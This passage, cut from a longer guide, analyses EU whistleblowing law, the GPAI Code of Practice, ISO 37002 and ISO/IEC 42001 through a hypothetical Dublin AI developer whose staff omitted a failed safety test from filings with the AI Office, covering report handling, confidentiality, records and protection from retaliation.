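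Of these options, an ombudsperson with a fixed contract and direct access to non-executive directors seems best for reports about the chief executive. But like any outside handler, the ombudsperson can't make the board postpone the release, even after telling it that the researcher is right, because dealing with the breach remains the company's job.

Under Recital 62, no internal arrangement will always be good enough. A competent authority would be better placed than the company if, for example, the "ultimate responsibility holder" is involved or someone might conceal or destroy evidence. Both could be true in Dublin, where the people who left out the test may control the logs.

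### Risk committees under the Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models may already have people who could take on part of this work. Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice requires signatories that provide models with systemic risk to define clearly who is responsible for managing that risk at every level of the organisation. It divides risk management into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who may hold it |
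|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk process, checking it and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, with no responsibility for research or products |
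| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, for example |

The arrangement in the right-hand column is optional. A signatory that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but others may divide the responsibilities differently. The conditions are lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. At these companies, a single board member can have primary responsibility for oversight. One executive must support and monitor the risk process, but the Code does not repeat the rule that this executive must have no responsibility for research or products. The separation of roles is therefore weakest in the companies where people are most likely to hold several jobs. The 300-person company in Dublin might well qualify for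 the lighter conditions, depending on its finances.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that part of Commitment 8 most needs clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, its context in related law and its purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist for providers. It also notes that a provider must describe how it has allocated the four responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk. This is useful for whistleblowing because signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office. A company that has told the Office that a certain committee oversees its risk process would find it hard to tell a researcher that nobody above the head of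 product handles such concerns.

Measure 8.1 neither requires these people to receive reports from staff nor prevents them from doing so. Whether they would count as impartial under Article 9 depends on which responsibility they hold. The risk owners would not be suitable, since a head of product, for example, would be judging a complaint about their own launch. The executive for support and monitoring looks more promising because they are separate from product work, but their responsibility includes conducting risk assessments. If a researcher reports that managers pressed the team to ignore an assessment, that executive may be a good handler. If the report is that the assessment itself was bad, as in the Dublin case, the executive has a conflict of interest despite their separation from product work.

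Internal audit is a better fit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term for a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management works, is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The article draws on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide risk management. The first line makes the products and is responsible for their risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, gives the board an independent view. The Code's ownership, monitoring and assurance roles follow much the same division.

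Schuett proposes that internal audit could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This suits Article 9 because auditors do not build or approve models, already know how to conduct an enquiry and can go to the board without asking the chief executive. Recital 56 also lists the chief audit executive. But Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. At an AI developer the second problem may be more common, because an auditor trained on financial controls could follow the whole procedure and still not see why a missing test matters.

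Measure 8.2 of the Code could help with this, because it commits signatories to have their management bodies oversee the allocation of suitable resources (including staff, money, access to information and computing power) to the people who hold the four responsibilities. An auditor with these resources could rerun the failed test. If the company makes that auditor its handler under Article 9, reports about systemic risk will reach someone who can check them, which the directive alone does not guarantee.

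The oversight committee is the natural place for a report about the chief executive or a launch, though this is doubtful if the board itself approved the launch. The Code also allows a trust to take this role, since it accepts "another suitable independent body", a phrase it does not define. Its glossary defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is otherwise free from its control. That definition is a sensible standard for a trust or ombudsperson that a company presents as independent, although it was not written for oversight bodies and a board committee could never meet it.

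However, a company could not simply designate its risk committee as its whistleblowing channel. Under the Code, the committee deals with systemic risk, whereas the channel must also take reports about privacy, competition law and everything else the directive covers. If an American parent has signed the Code and the researcher works for its Irish subsidiary, the committee also belongs to a different legal entity, and on the Commission's reading it cannot replace the subsidiary's own channel. The Irish handler could still ask the researcher for permission to send the report to the committee.

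Involving the oversight committee adds influence over the release. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, signatories decide whether to go ahead with a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and the committee supervises the process behind that decision. If the handler in Dublin brings it the missing test result in September, the committee can ask for a new assessment before 19 October. Article 9 does not oblige the handler to inform the committee, so the company would have to write that step into its own procedure.

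## Confidentiality, anonymity and records

When a handler takes a report to an oversight committee or asks an engineer to check a test log, more people might be able to work out who made the report. Article 16 of the directive limits who may learn the reporter's identity. A manager can't easily punish someone without knowing who they are, and in the preamble the European Parliament and Council describe confidentiality as an essential way to prevent retaliation.

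### Who may know the name

Under Article 16(1), only the "authorised staff members" who receive reports or follow up on them may learn the reporting person's identity without that person's explicit consent. In the Dublin case this excludes the researcher's manager, the chief executive and the board, unless the company has authorised one of them to handle reports. The rule also covers any other information from which someone could deduce the identity, directly or indirectly. A handler who deletes the name and forwards the rest may still break the rule, for example if the text mentions that the author joined the team in June.

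The directive does not specify how people must give consent. German law requires a separate consent in text form for each disclosure, and the disclosure must be necessary for follow-up. A checkbox on a web form that lets the company share a report "within the group as needed" would not be enough. The handler at a German subsidiary would have to get the researcher's consent before sending their name to headquarters in San Francisco, and again before giving it to an outside expert.

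Without the reporter's consent, Article 16(2) allows disclosure of their identity only where EU or national law imposes a necessary and proportionate obligation, in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. Such an obligation may, for example, protect the accused person's right to a defence. The exception does not cover a company's own inquiry, so the company cannot name the researcher just because its disciplinary policy entitles employees to know their accuser.

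The reporting person must normally be warned before the disclosure, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or court case. A competent authority must also explain its reasons in writing. German law places both duties on internal reporting offices too. The European Commission found in 2024 that several member states had written the exception too loosely, for example by omitting the link to an investigation or court case. Several had also failed to enact the safeguards correctly.

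The exception does not clearly cover the AI Office, because the Office is not a national authority. If the Office asks the Dublin company for every internal complaint about a model, the company should, on the wording of Article 16(2), remove anything that identifies the researcher or ask for the researcher's consent. But Recital 82 refers to "authorities" without specifying national ones, so a court might extend the exception to the Office. An order from an American court is probably not an obligation under "Union or national law", but it would bind an American parent company. The Irish handler therefore has good reason to send the parent in California a summary and keep the report in Dublin.

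Confidentiality ends if the reporting person deliberately reveals their identity in a public disclosure. German law also denies confidentiality to people who report false information intentionally or through gross negligence. Article 16 has no such exception, although Germany could argue that a grossly negligent person lacked the "reasonable grounds" that Article 6 requires for protection. An honest misreading of a test log would not normally be gross negligence. Still, a researcher who can't tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from a faulty test may worry about who will later judge any mistake.

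### Confidential and anonymous reports

A report is confidential if the handler knows who made it and keeps the name secret, and anonymous if even the handler does not know. The directive requires every internal channel to be confidential, but Article 6(2) lets each member state decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. Whatever the state decides, a person who reports anonymously and suffers retaliation after someone identifies them has the same protection as other reporting persons.

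National laws differ on anonymous reports. In Germany, internal reporting offices "should" deal with any they receive, but employers need not design their channels to allow them. A German company may offer a web form that requires a name, but its handler should still read an unsigned letter. Spain's Law 2/2023 requires internal channels to accept anonymous reports. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act lets whoever receives an anonymous report decide whether to accept it. Italy's whistleblowing decree, *Decreto Legislativo 10.03.2023 n.24* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2023), expressly protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, including those who went to an EU body.

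Of the 24 national laws that the European Commission assessed, about half regulate anonymous reports. Most of those require competent authorities, or all organisations with channels, to accept anonymous reports and follow them up. A few of these laws relax the duties to acknowledge such reports, give feedback or follow up, and one country has an entirely different procedure for them. The Commission holds that if a state requires organisations to accept anonymous reports, it must treat those reports like any others.

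A handler can treat anonymous reports the same as named ones only if the handler can reply to the reporter. A reporting platform can make this possible by giving the reporter a case number and a mailbox that doesn't reveal their name. The AI Office's tool also accepts anonymous reports.

Anonymity protects a researcher from a careless or disloyal handler, but it also makes a careful handler's work harder. A handler who doesn't know who the reporter is can't warn them before taking a risky step. The handler also may not realise which details would identify the reporter, and might even ask the reporter's closest colleague for technical advice. An anonymous reporter who later loses their job may have to prove that they made the report, so it helps to keep the case number and a copy of the report.

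### Five people and one test result

Anonymity gives little protection to a person whose report reveals who wrote it, which can easily happen in a small evaluation team. Suppose five people at the Dublin company saw the failed safety test: the head of evaluations and four researchers. On Monday 7 September, one of the researchers reports that the head left the result out of the documents for the AI Office. The researcher writes that the model gave usable help with a dangerous task in 14 of 50 attempts, and that this figure was in the draft of 2 September but not in the version of 4 September.

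Even if the head of evaluations sees the report without a name, the head knows who did not write it, which leaves four possible authors. According to the document system's access log, only three of the four opened the draft of 2 September, and only one of those three opened it again on Sunday 6 September, the day before the report.

| What the head of evaluations knows | Possible authors |
|---|---|
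| The report mentions the failed test | 5 |
| The head did not write it | 4 |
| The author had compared the two versions | 3 |
| One person reopened the draft on Sunday | 1 |

None of this is proof, since the person who opened the file on Sunday might have been finishing other work. But a manager can retaliate without proof, and with four candidates, the head might pick whoever had complained most in meetings.

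Article 16 clearly covers the score and the comparison of drafts, because both help to identify the author. The handler must not show them to the head without the researcher's consent. It is less clear whether Article 16 covers the access log. The company's systems created the log before the report, for security reasons, and the head may be entitled to read it. Article 16 restricts disclosure, and if the head guesses a name from the log, the handler has not disclosed it.

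Recital 84, which concerns limits on data protection rights, refers to preventing "attempts to find out the identity" of reporting persons, but no article of the directive expressly forbids a manager from trying to identify a reporting person. Such an attempt could arguably count as hindering reporting, for which Article 23 requires penalties. A company can largely close this gap by limiting who can search its logs and banning their use to identify reporting persons. The problem is probably worst at developers with good security, because they have strong reasons to record who opens sensitive files.

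### What the handler can do

The handler should first ask the researcher who else knows about the result, whether they have already complained about it, and which details only they could have known. These messages should go through the reporting platform or a private email address, since administrators may be able to read work email.

Under Article 9, the channel must prevent unauthorised staff from gaining access. That includes system administrators, so an AI developer may have to store reports outside its ordinary document system. It should also be careful about using its own model to transcribe interviews, because engineers with access to the usage logs might be able to read them. When the handler needs an engineer to assess a test, the company can authorise one for that case only. German law also allows people who support the handler to know the reporter's identity.

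Rewording the allegation also protects the researcher. A handler who asks the head of evaluations why a result of 14 out of 50 disappeared between two drafts reveals almost everything in the report. The handler could get the same answer, without revealing what the researcher knew, by asking which tests the team ran on the model and which of them it included in the documents. The handler must keep the original wording in the record, because a vaguer version may be weaker evidence.

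The inquiry can also cover more than the report does. The handler could request test records for several recent models and a month of access logs for the whole department. All five people should answer the same questions, including the reporter, because others would notice if one person were not interviewed. A company that regularly audits its evaluations can make these requests as part of an audit. If it has never held one, and the first starts three days after the report, staff will probably guess that a report prompted it.

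A wider inquiry takes longer, and the company plans to release the model on 19 October. Taking a few extra days to protect the researcher would be reasonable, but spending a month on unrelated models would leave almost no time to act. The handler should get the missing result from the company's own files as early as possible, so that the inquiry can rely on that evidence instead of the report.

These precautions cannot always hide who reported. If the researcher openly objected on 3 September to leaving out the result, colleagues will suspect them whatever the handler does. If the head gave the order to the researcher in private, any description of the allegation would identify the researcher. The handler should explain this before approaching the head, so that the researcher can decide whether to accept the risk or report to the AI Office instead, although an investigation by the Office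 might also point to them. Once colleagues know or suspect who reported, the researcher has to rely on the ban on retaliation.

### What the company records, and for how long

Article 18 requires a record of every report, including one that the handler closes immediately. Under recital 86, the company must be able to retrieve each report, and authorities should be able to use the information as evidence where appropriate. The record can also help the researcher prove that the company knew about the missing test six weeks before the release.

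The permitted form depends on how the person made the report:

| Type of oral report | What the company may keep | Does Article 18 require consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded telephone line or voice message | A recording, or a complete and accurate transcript | Yes |
| Unrecorded telephone line | Accurate minutes | No |
| Face-to-face meeting | A recording, or accurate minutes | Yes |

The company must offer the reporting person the chance to check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. This matters for technical reports because a handler might write that a model "failed a test" when the researcher said it failed only with its safeguards switched off. But a signature puts the researcher's name on the document, which is another reason to restrict access to the file.

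A recording can reveal who made a report, because colleagues may recognise the voice. Under Germany's whistleblower protection act, a handler who doesn't have the caller's consent to record or transcribe a call must write a summary instead. If the handler uses a recording to prepare a written record, they must delete the recording once the written record is finished.

The directive lets companies keep reports only as long as is necessary and proportionate to comply with it or with other EU or national law. It sets no limit in years, but some member states do. Germany requires deletion three years after the case closes, but allows longer storage where this is necessary and proportionate to meet a legal requirement. Italy lets companies keep the documents only as long as they need them to deal with the report, and for no more than five years after communicating the final outcome. Spain's maximum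 is ten years.

If the Dublin company were in Germany and closed the case on 9 December 2026, it would normally have to delete the record by 9 December 2029. In Italy, it could keep the record until 9 December 2031 at the latest if it communicated the outcome on the day it closed the case. Italy's five-year period starts only when the company communicates the outcome, but even if it never does, it must delete the record once it no longer needs it.

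Even five years may be too short for some AI cases. People could still be using a model, or products built on it, when the harm that a researcher warned about occurs. By then the company might have deleted the best evidence that it was warned. But keeping every report indefinitely would be unfair to people cleared by an inquiry. Where national law allows an extension, the company should decide case by case and record its reason.

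Under Article 17 of the Directive, a company may not collect personal data that are "manifestly not relevant" to a report, and it must delete any it collects by accident without undue delay. If the researcher attaches a long chat thread in which a colleague mentions an illness, the handler should remove that message and keep the discussion of the test. Because the rule covers only data that are "manifestly" irrelevant, the handler may keep a message whose relevance is unclear while they check whether it matters.

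Italy also requires organisations to base the security of their channels on a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people whose data they process. Its anti-corruption authority issued new guidelines on internal channels on 26 November 2025, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Italy’s National Anti-Corruption Authority has adopted new Guidelines*. The data protection authority, Garante Privacy, had given its opinion on the draft in October, in *Parere sugli schemi di “Linee guida in materia di whistleblowing* (2025).

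### The rights of the person accused

The head of evaluations may have done nothing wrong, for example if the test was faulty and the team had good reason to leave it out. Article 22 of the directive entitles accused people, whom it calls "persons concerned", to the presumption of innocence, a fair trial and an effective remedy. They also have the right to be heard and to see their file. Under Article 25, national laws that favour reporting persons may not weaken these protections.

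The directive does not specify when an employer must tell an employee about an allegation or hear their side. The Italian decree in the Gazzetta Ufficiale gives the accused person a right to be heard on request, which can be done through written comments and documents. In Dublin, the handler would be wise to secure the test files first and then hear the head of evaluations before reaching any conclusion.

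The accused person's name also needs protection, but the directive is less clear about an employer's duty to protect it. Article 22 requires competent authorities to protect the name while their investigation continues. It also extends the identity protections in Articles 12, 17 and 18 to accused people, but it does not mention Article 16. There is still a good argument that employers must keep the name confidential, because Article 9 requires them to protect "any third party mentioned in the report" and, under recital 100, member states should protect the accused person's identity.

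German law's confidentiality duty clearly covers the people a report is about and others it names, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes. The exceptions are wider than for the reporting person, since the handler may disclose an accused person's name without consent if an internal investigation requires it. This difference is sensible because the handler could hardly investigate the head of evaluations without naming that person to some of the witnesses. Italy protects the names of accused people until the proceedings end, with the same guarantees as for reporting persons.

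The accused can also seek information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and any available information about its source. A report accusing the head of evaluations contains data about the head, so an access request could expose the researcher who made it. Article 14 also normally requires a company that obtains data about someone from another person to inform the subject of the data within a month, even if they have not asked.

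The GDPR limits these rights. Providing a copy of the data must not harm the rights of others, and a company may delay notice under Article 14 if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of the inquiry. Under Recital 84 of the whistleblowing directive, member states should also restrict accused people's data rights where necessary to stop them from identifying the reporting person or obstructing an investigation, but only for as long as necessary. Italy limits the right of access and other data rights through its national privacy code.

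A handler should therefore not automatically refuse the head's whole request. The head could receive the substance of the allegation and the handler's conclusions, without the source, the score or the comparison of drafts. During the inquiry, even confirming that a report arrived on 7 September might reveal too much, because the head could use that date and the access log to identify the researcher. The risk of obstruction falls once the inquiry is over, but the researcher's identity may still need protection.

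The right to a defence conflicts most sharply with keeping the reporter's identity secret when the company wants to discipline someone. If the missing result is in the company's own files, the head can explain or dispute it without knowing who reported it. But if the case depends on one researcher's account of a private conversation, the head can't properly challenge that account without knowing who gave it.

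Under Italian law, if the disciplinary charge rests on evidence separate from the report, the company may not reveal the reporting person's identity, even if the report led it to that evidence. If the charge rests at least partly on the report, and the accused person needs the reporting person's name to mount a defence, the company may use the report only if the reporting person expressly agrees to be named. This protects both sides, but the company may be unable to punish the head even if it believes the researcher. It can still put the missing test back into the documents for the AI Office, because correcting them doesn't require anyone to know who reported the omission.

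## What ISO 37002 adds

The directive leaves much in the Dublin case to the handler's judgement. It does not require the handler to prioritise a report about an imminent release, or to assess in advance whether someone might punish the researcher. ISO 37002 covers both points and gives responsibilities to the board and senior managers as well as the handler.

ISO offers the introduction, scope and definitions of ISO 37002 as a free preview but sells the full text, which costs €144 before tax in Ireland. Public accounts of the remaining clauses come largely from organisations that sell related services. These include accounts by Speeki, which assesses companies' whistleblowing systems, WeMoral, a whistleblowing vendor that published the guide *ISO 37002*, and PECB, a training body that published *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*. The three accounts agree on the main points,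 but Speeki often writes that the standard "requires" something when the standard's text uses only "should".

### A management system

ISO defines a management system as a set of connected elements that an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and processes to achieve them. A hotline is only one such element. Clauses 4 to 10 follow the same order as ISO's other management standards, so a company that already has a system for quality or information security can add whistleblowing to it. The examples below show how the Dublin company might apply each clause.

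| Clause | Subject | Example at the Dublin company |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | What the organisation does, whom it affects and what the system covers | Decide whether contractors and customers may use the channel |
| 5. Leadership | Commitment, policy and roles | Name a board member who receives reports about the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Risks, objectives and changes | Plan for reports that arrive just before a launch |
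| 7. Support | Resources, skills, training, communication and records | Give the handler a budget for rerunning tests |
| 8. Operation | Receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding reports | Investigate the missing test |
| 9. Evaluation | Measurement, internal audit and management review | Ask staff whether they would trust the channel |
| 10. Improvement | Correcting faults and improving the system | Change the procedure if a report sat unread for a week |

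### The board, senior managers and the whistleblowing function

The governing body is the person or group with ultimate accountability for the organisation, such as a board of directors. According to Speeki, clause 5.1.1 makes it responsible for approving the whistleblowing policy, setting objectives and checking managers' progress towards them. It should also ensure that the system has enough resources and review its operation at planned intervals. Article 9 of the directive does not require a board to find out whether its company's channel works.

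Top management should establish the policy, promote what the standard calls a "speak-up/listen-up culture", and give authority to the whistleblowing management function, the person or people who run the system. According to Speeki's *Is your company bought in on the whistleblowing programme?*, that function reports on the system's performance to both the governing body and top management. Reporting to the governing body matters because a whistleblower may have reason to fear a senior manager. PECB gives the example of the chief executive of Barclays, who was fined more than £600,000 in 2018 for using the bank's security team to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

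In a corporate group, who holds these responsibilities depends on how much of the group the system covers. If it covers only an Irish subsidiary, "top management" means the people who run that subsidiary, and they may have no say over a model trained in California. If it covers the whole group, the parent's board is responsible. A group-wide system is more useful for a developer that makes its release decisions at headquarters.

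WeMoral lists eight qualities that clause 7.2 expects of people who protect whistleblowers or investigate reports: trustworthiness, emotional intelligence, diplomacy, impartiality, integrity, leadership, confidentiality and sound judgement. The list does not include technical knowledge. Speeki adds that investigators should be suitably qualified, which at an AI developer ought to mean that someone on the case can read a test log.

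### What counts as wrongdoing

ISO defines wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". A note to the definition gives examples, and states that the list is not complete:

- breaches of national or international law, such as fraud and corruption
- breaches of the organisation's policies, its code of conduct or another relevant code
- gross negligence, bullying, harassment, discrimination, unauthorised use of funds or resources, abuse of authority, conflicts of interest, and gross waste or mismanagement
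- acts or omissions that result in damage or a risk of harm to human rights, the environment, public health and safety, safe working practices or the public interest

A second note covers wrongdoing or harm in the past, present or future. A third allows people to judge potential harm by a single event or a series.

Wrongdoing therefore includes more than breaking the law. A lawful act qualifies if it can cause harm, and the last group in the list expressly includes acts that create only a risk. The definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity of harm. It also covers breaches of a company's own rules, so a developer that skips a test promised in its safety policy commits wrongdoing even if no law required the test.

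Under ISO's definition, a general belief that advanced AI is dangerous does not describe wrongdoing unless the person connects it to something that someone did, failed to do or is likely to do. The whistleblower must also reasonably believe that the information is true, which ISO explains as a belief that a person in the same circumstances would share. This condition applies to the information reported, so a researcher who accurately reports a test score meets it even if colleagues disagree about how much danger the score indicates.

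A company can further narrow the subject of reports. Clause 4.3 covers how an organisation determines the scope of its own system, and ISO's introduction describes the guidance as adaptable, so a developer could probably claim to follow ISO 37002 while accepting only reports of illegal conduct. Its staff need to read the company's policy to know what they can report, because the standard's definition does not determine this.

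The draft ISO circulated in 2020 listed "unethical behavior" first among its examples of wrongdoing, but the final text omits it. This probably matters little, because unethical conduct that can cause harm still fits the definition. But a researcher who objects to a project on moral grounds has to explain what harm it could do.

### Receiving a report and deciding what comes first

The standard's four steps are receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. To receive reports, the organisation should offer several channels, at least one separate from the normal management hierarchy. WeMoral quotes clause 8.1 as suggesting an immediate automatic acknowledgement and then "a personalised message within three working days". The Dublin researcher, who reported on Monday 7 September, would hear from a person by Thursday 10 September, while the directive allows until Monday 14 September.

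The next step begins with triage, a first assessment in which the handler categorises the report, takes preliminary measures, sets its priority and assigns it to someone. ISO suggests considering the likelihood and severity of the impact on staff, the organisation and other interested parties, including the public. The handler also checks whether the report falls within the system's scope, and decides whether to refer it to the police or a regulator and whether to secure evidence before anyone hears of the allegation.

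Triage is useful at an AI developer because a channel that accepts reports of any potential harm will receive some that matter far more than others. But the definition does not specify how to combine likelihood and severity, and a common method, scoring each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores, could badly misrank reports. A well-documented case of bullying might score 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, making 15. A report of a hidden test result that could contribute to mass casualties might score 2 and 5, making 10, and so be handled later. A scale that stops at 5 also cannot distinguish one death from thousands. It would be safer to give any credible report of large-scale harm immediate attention, however unlikely the harm seems.

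The preliminary measures could include asking the board to postpone a release. This is an advantage over Article 9, which does not mention interim steps, although the standard cannot oblige the board to agree.

### Assessing the risk to the reporter

Clause 8.3.2 separately addresses the risk to the person who reported. As Speeki describes it, the organisation should assess this risk for every report as soon as it arrives, considering how likely it is that someone will discover the reporter's identity, whether the reporter already faces a threat, and what would reduce that threat. The handler then reviews the protective measures at each later step.

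For the Dublin researcher, the assessment would record that only five people saw the failed test and that the access log points to one of them. It should also note who decides the researcher's next pay review or contract renewal. If that is the head of evaluations, the company could have someone else make these decisions, preferably for the whole team, so that the change does not reveal the source.

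The standard's term for what the organisation must guard against is "detrimental conduct". ISO defines it as an act or omission, whether threatened, proposed or actual, that can harm a whistleblower or another relevant person in connection with whistleblowing. The examples include dismissal, demotion, a change in duties, poor performance ratings, isolation and disclosing the whistleblower's identity. Two of the notes go beyond the ordinary meaning of retaliation:

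- Failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm also counts. A handler who carelessly forwards the researcher's email commits detrimental conduct without wishing the researcher any harm.
- The people at risk include "perceived" whistleblowers. If the head of evaluations guesses wrong and punishes a colleague who reported nothing, the definition covers that colleague too.

A company may still discipline a whistleblower for misconduct or poor performance unrelated to the report. Managers who want to retaliate will often give that as their reason, so it helps if the handler has a record of how managers rated the researcher before 7 September.

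### Investigation and support

Addressing a report usually means investigating it. ISO defines an investigation as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing whether wrongdoing has occurred, is occurring "or is likely to occur", and how far it extends. Like the directive, this definition covers documents the Dublin company has not yet sent.

According to Speeki, the investigation should have clear terms of reference and enough resources, and the organisation should use outside investigators if it cannot ensure impartiality itself. Clause 8.4 also covers protecting the accused person, who is presumed innocent, and others such as witnesses. Speeki recommends separating the people who investigate from those who protect the whistleblower. This makes sense because an investigator who needs the whistleblower's testimony may be too quick to accept a risk to the whistleblower.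 A small start-up may not have enough people to separate these roles without outside help.

PECB explains that support can be emotional, financial, legal or reputational. If the whistleblower has already suffered harm, clause 8.4.3 recommends restoring them to the position they would otherwise have had. For example, a researcher removed from the company's next model project would return to it and receive any lost bonus. That can be hard to arrange in AI, where the project may be over by the time the company admits its mistake. PECB also mentions an apology and compensation.

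### Closing the case and learning from it

Under clause 8.5, the organisation formally closes a case by documenting the findings, acting on any recommendations and telling the whistleblower the result. The directive is unclear on whether an employer must share the result. The organisation should also keep monitoring how the whistleblower is treated at work, since a manager can wait six months before retaliating, for example by blocking a promotion.

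The company then considers what to change. If the test was left out because one person prepared all the documents for the AI Office, the company could require someone from another team to check them against the test logs. This would be worthwhile even if the investigation found an honest mistake.

Clause 9 extends the review to the whole system. Speeki lists indicators that include the time taken to acknowledge and close reports, the share that investigators confirm, and how many whistleblowers later leave the organisation. Staff surveys can measure whether people know about the channel and trust it. Speeki quotes the standard's warning that the number of reports is "not always a true reflection of the level of wrongdoing occurring", and that an absence of reports should raise questions about the system.

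For the Dublin company, with 300 staff, percentages would mean little if only a handful of people reported each year. The board would learn more by reading an anonymised account of each case, provided the details did not identify anyone. It should also ask how many serious safety problems came to light in other ways, because each is one the channel may have missed.

### The directive and the standard compared

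| | Directive | ISO 37002 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds member states, whose laws bind employers | Voluntary |
| Subject matter | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Acts or omissions that can cause harm |
| Who may report | Workers; companies may also admit others with a work-related connection | Staff, union representatives and people at business partners, including customers and investors; also former and prospective holders of these roles |
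| Handler | An impartial person or department | A function with authority to run the system and a reporting line to the board |
| Acknowledgement | Within seven days | Immediately, then personally within three working days |
| Feedback | Within three months at most | Throughout the case, within a reasonable time |
| Anonymity | Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports | The organisation may accept them, but should explain the drawbacks |
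| Records | A record of every report, kept no longer than necessary | Documentation of each step, with protection against loss and misuse |
| Protection | A ban on retaliation, with a reversed burden of proof | Advance risk assessment, support and restoration, but no legal remedy |
| Measurement | No performance indicators for companies | Indicators, internal audits and management reviews |

ISO 37002's list of whistleblowers could help people outside the developer. For example, an engineer at a hospital that buys access to a model counts as a whistleblower under the standard because the hospital is a customer. The engineer's position under the directive is less certain because the directive does not mention customers' staff.

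The directive is stricter on the timing of feedback, because the standard sets no upper limit on what counts as "reasonable". A company that took five months to answer might satisfy ISO 37002 and still break national law.

### Why there is no certificate

ISO 37002 is a set of guidelines, so it uses "should" where a standard with requirements uses "shall". PECB describes it as a "Type B" standard, a kind that ISO does not intend for certification. An auditor can certify that a company meets a requirement, but has no fixed test for whether it has adequately considered a recommendation. Speeki sells assessments against the standard but acknowledges that the result is not a certificate.

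Companies can be certified to two related standards, ISO 37001 on preventing bribery and ISO 37301 on complying with legal and other obligations. The 2025 edition of ISO 37001 refers to ISO 37002 for whistleblowing, according to WeMoral. A researcher can learn little from either certificate about how the company would handle a report of a dangerous model.

Following ISO 37002 does not prove that a company complies with the law. An American developer could run an excellent central system in San Francisco, with prompt replies and regular board reviews. On the Commission's reading, its 300-person Irish subsidiary would still break the rules if it had no channel of its own. Speeki writes that courts and regulators increasingly refer to the standard when judging whether a system is adequate, but it names no cases and has an interest in the claim.

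The standard also gives the researcher no legal protection. If the company dismisses the researcher, a court will apply national whistleblowing and employment law, and clause 8.4.3 will help only if the employer chooses to follow it. The standard could matter indirectly if the company has copied its recommendations into an employment contract or binding policy, but national law determines whether staff can enforce them.

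ISO confirmed the 2021 edition in July 2026 without changing the text, and no revision appears to be under way. The responsible committee, ISO/TC 309, has working groups on subjects including internal investigations, fraud controls and conflicts of interest, but ISO lists none on whistleblowing.

### The AI standard that companies can be certified against

AI developers can obtain a certificate for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, including assessments of risks and of how AI systems affect people. One annex lists controls, or specific measures for managing AI risks.

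Control A.3.3, as worded in Aviso Consultancy's *Reporting of concerns*, requires a company to set up a process through which people can raise concerns about its "role with respect to an AI system" at any stage from design to retirement. The concern need not involve a breach of law, and it can be about training and testing as well as release. The control does not mention confidentiality, an impartial handler, a deadline or protection from retaliation, so it leaves out almost everything that makes a channel safe to use.

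The control does not mention ISO 37002 either, though a company could use that standard to design the process. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* describes separate annexes with implementation guidance. Any reference to ISO 37002 in those annexes would be advice, and a company would not have to follow the standard's recommendations to be certified.

A certified company does not necessarily apply the control. Organisations must justify including or excluding each one, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A large AI developer would struggle to justify having no way to report concerns, but an employee who wants to be sure can ask which controls the company has adopted.

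CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the certificate. Mistral is not on the list, which CEPA does not present as complete. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that its AI management system had been certified.

Other certificates cover particular products. In November 2024, AWS announced one for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. AWS passed its first follow-up audit a year later. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models.

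These limits matter to staff because a process that auditors examined for one product may not exist elsewhere in the company. For example, Google Cloud's certificate may not cover a researcher's team at Google DeepMind.

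## Protection from retaliation and reporting outside the company

If the Dublin company fires the researcher for reporting the missing test, the researcher can rely in court on the Irish law that implements *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*. To qualify for protection, the researcher must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers, and must report it through a permitted route. Under the directive's preamble, motives are irrelevant, so a researcher who dislikes the head of evaluations is still protected.

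### What counts as retaliation

Article 19 bans retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Article 5 defines retaliation as an act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment. Article 19's examples include dismissal, demotion, transfers of duties, poor references, ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media and psychiatric referrals. They also include industry-wide blacklisting, which could end a researcher's career because so few companies train the most advanced models.

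The list is not exhaustive, so measures specific to AI developers can also count as retaliation. Taking the researcher off the next model's evaluation team would be a transfer of duties. Article 19 doesn't list cutting access to computing power or unreleased models, but doing so is probably "disadvantageous or unfair treatment" if the researcher can't work without them. The preamble lets employers take decisions that a report did not prompt, so the company may still restrict access for genuine security reasons, and most disputes will be about the employer's reasons.

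### Who has to prove the reason

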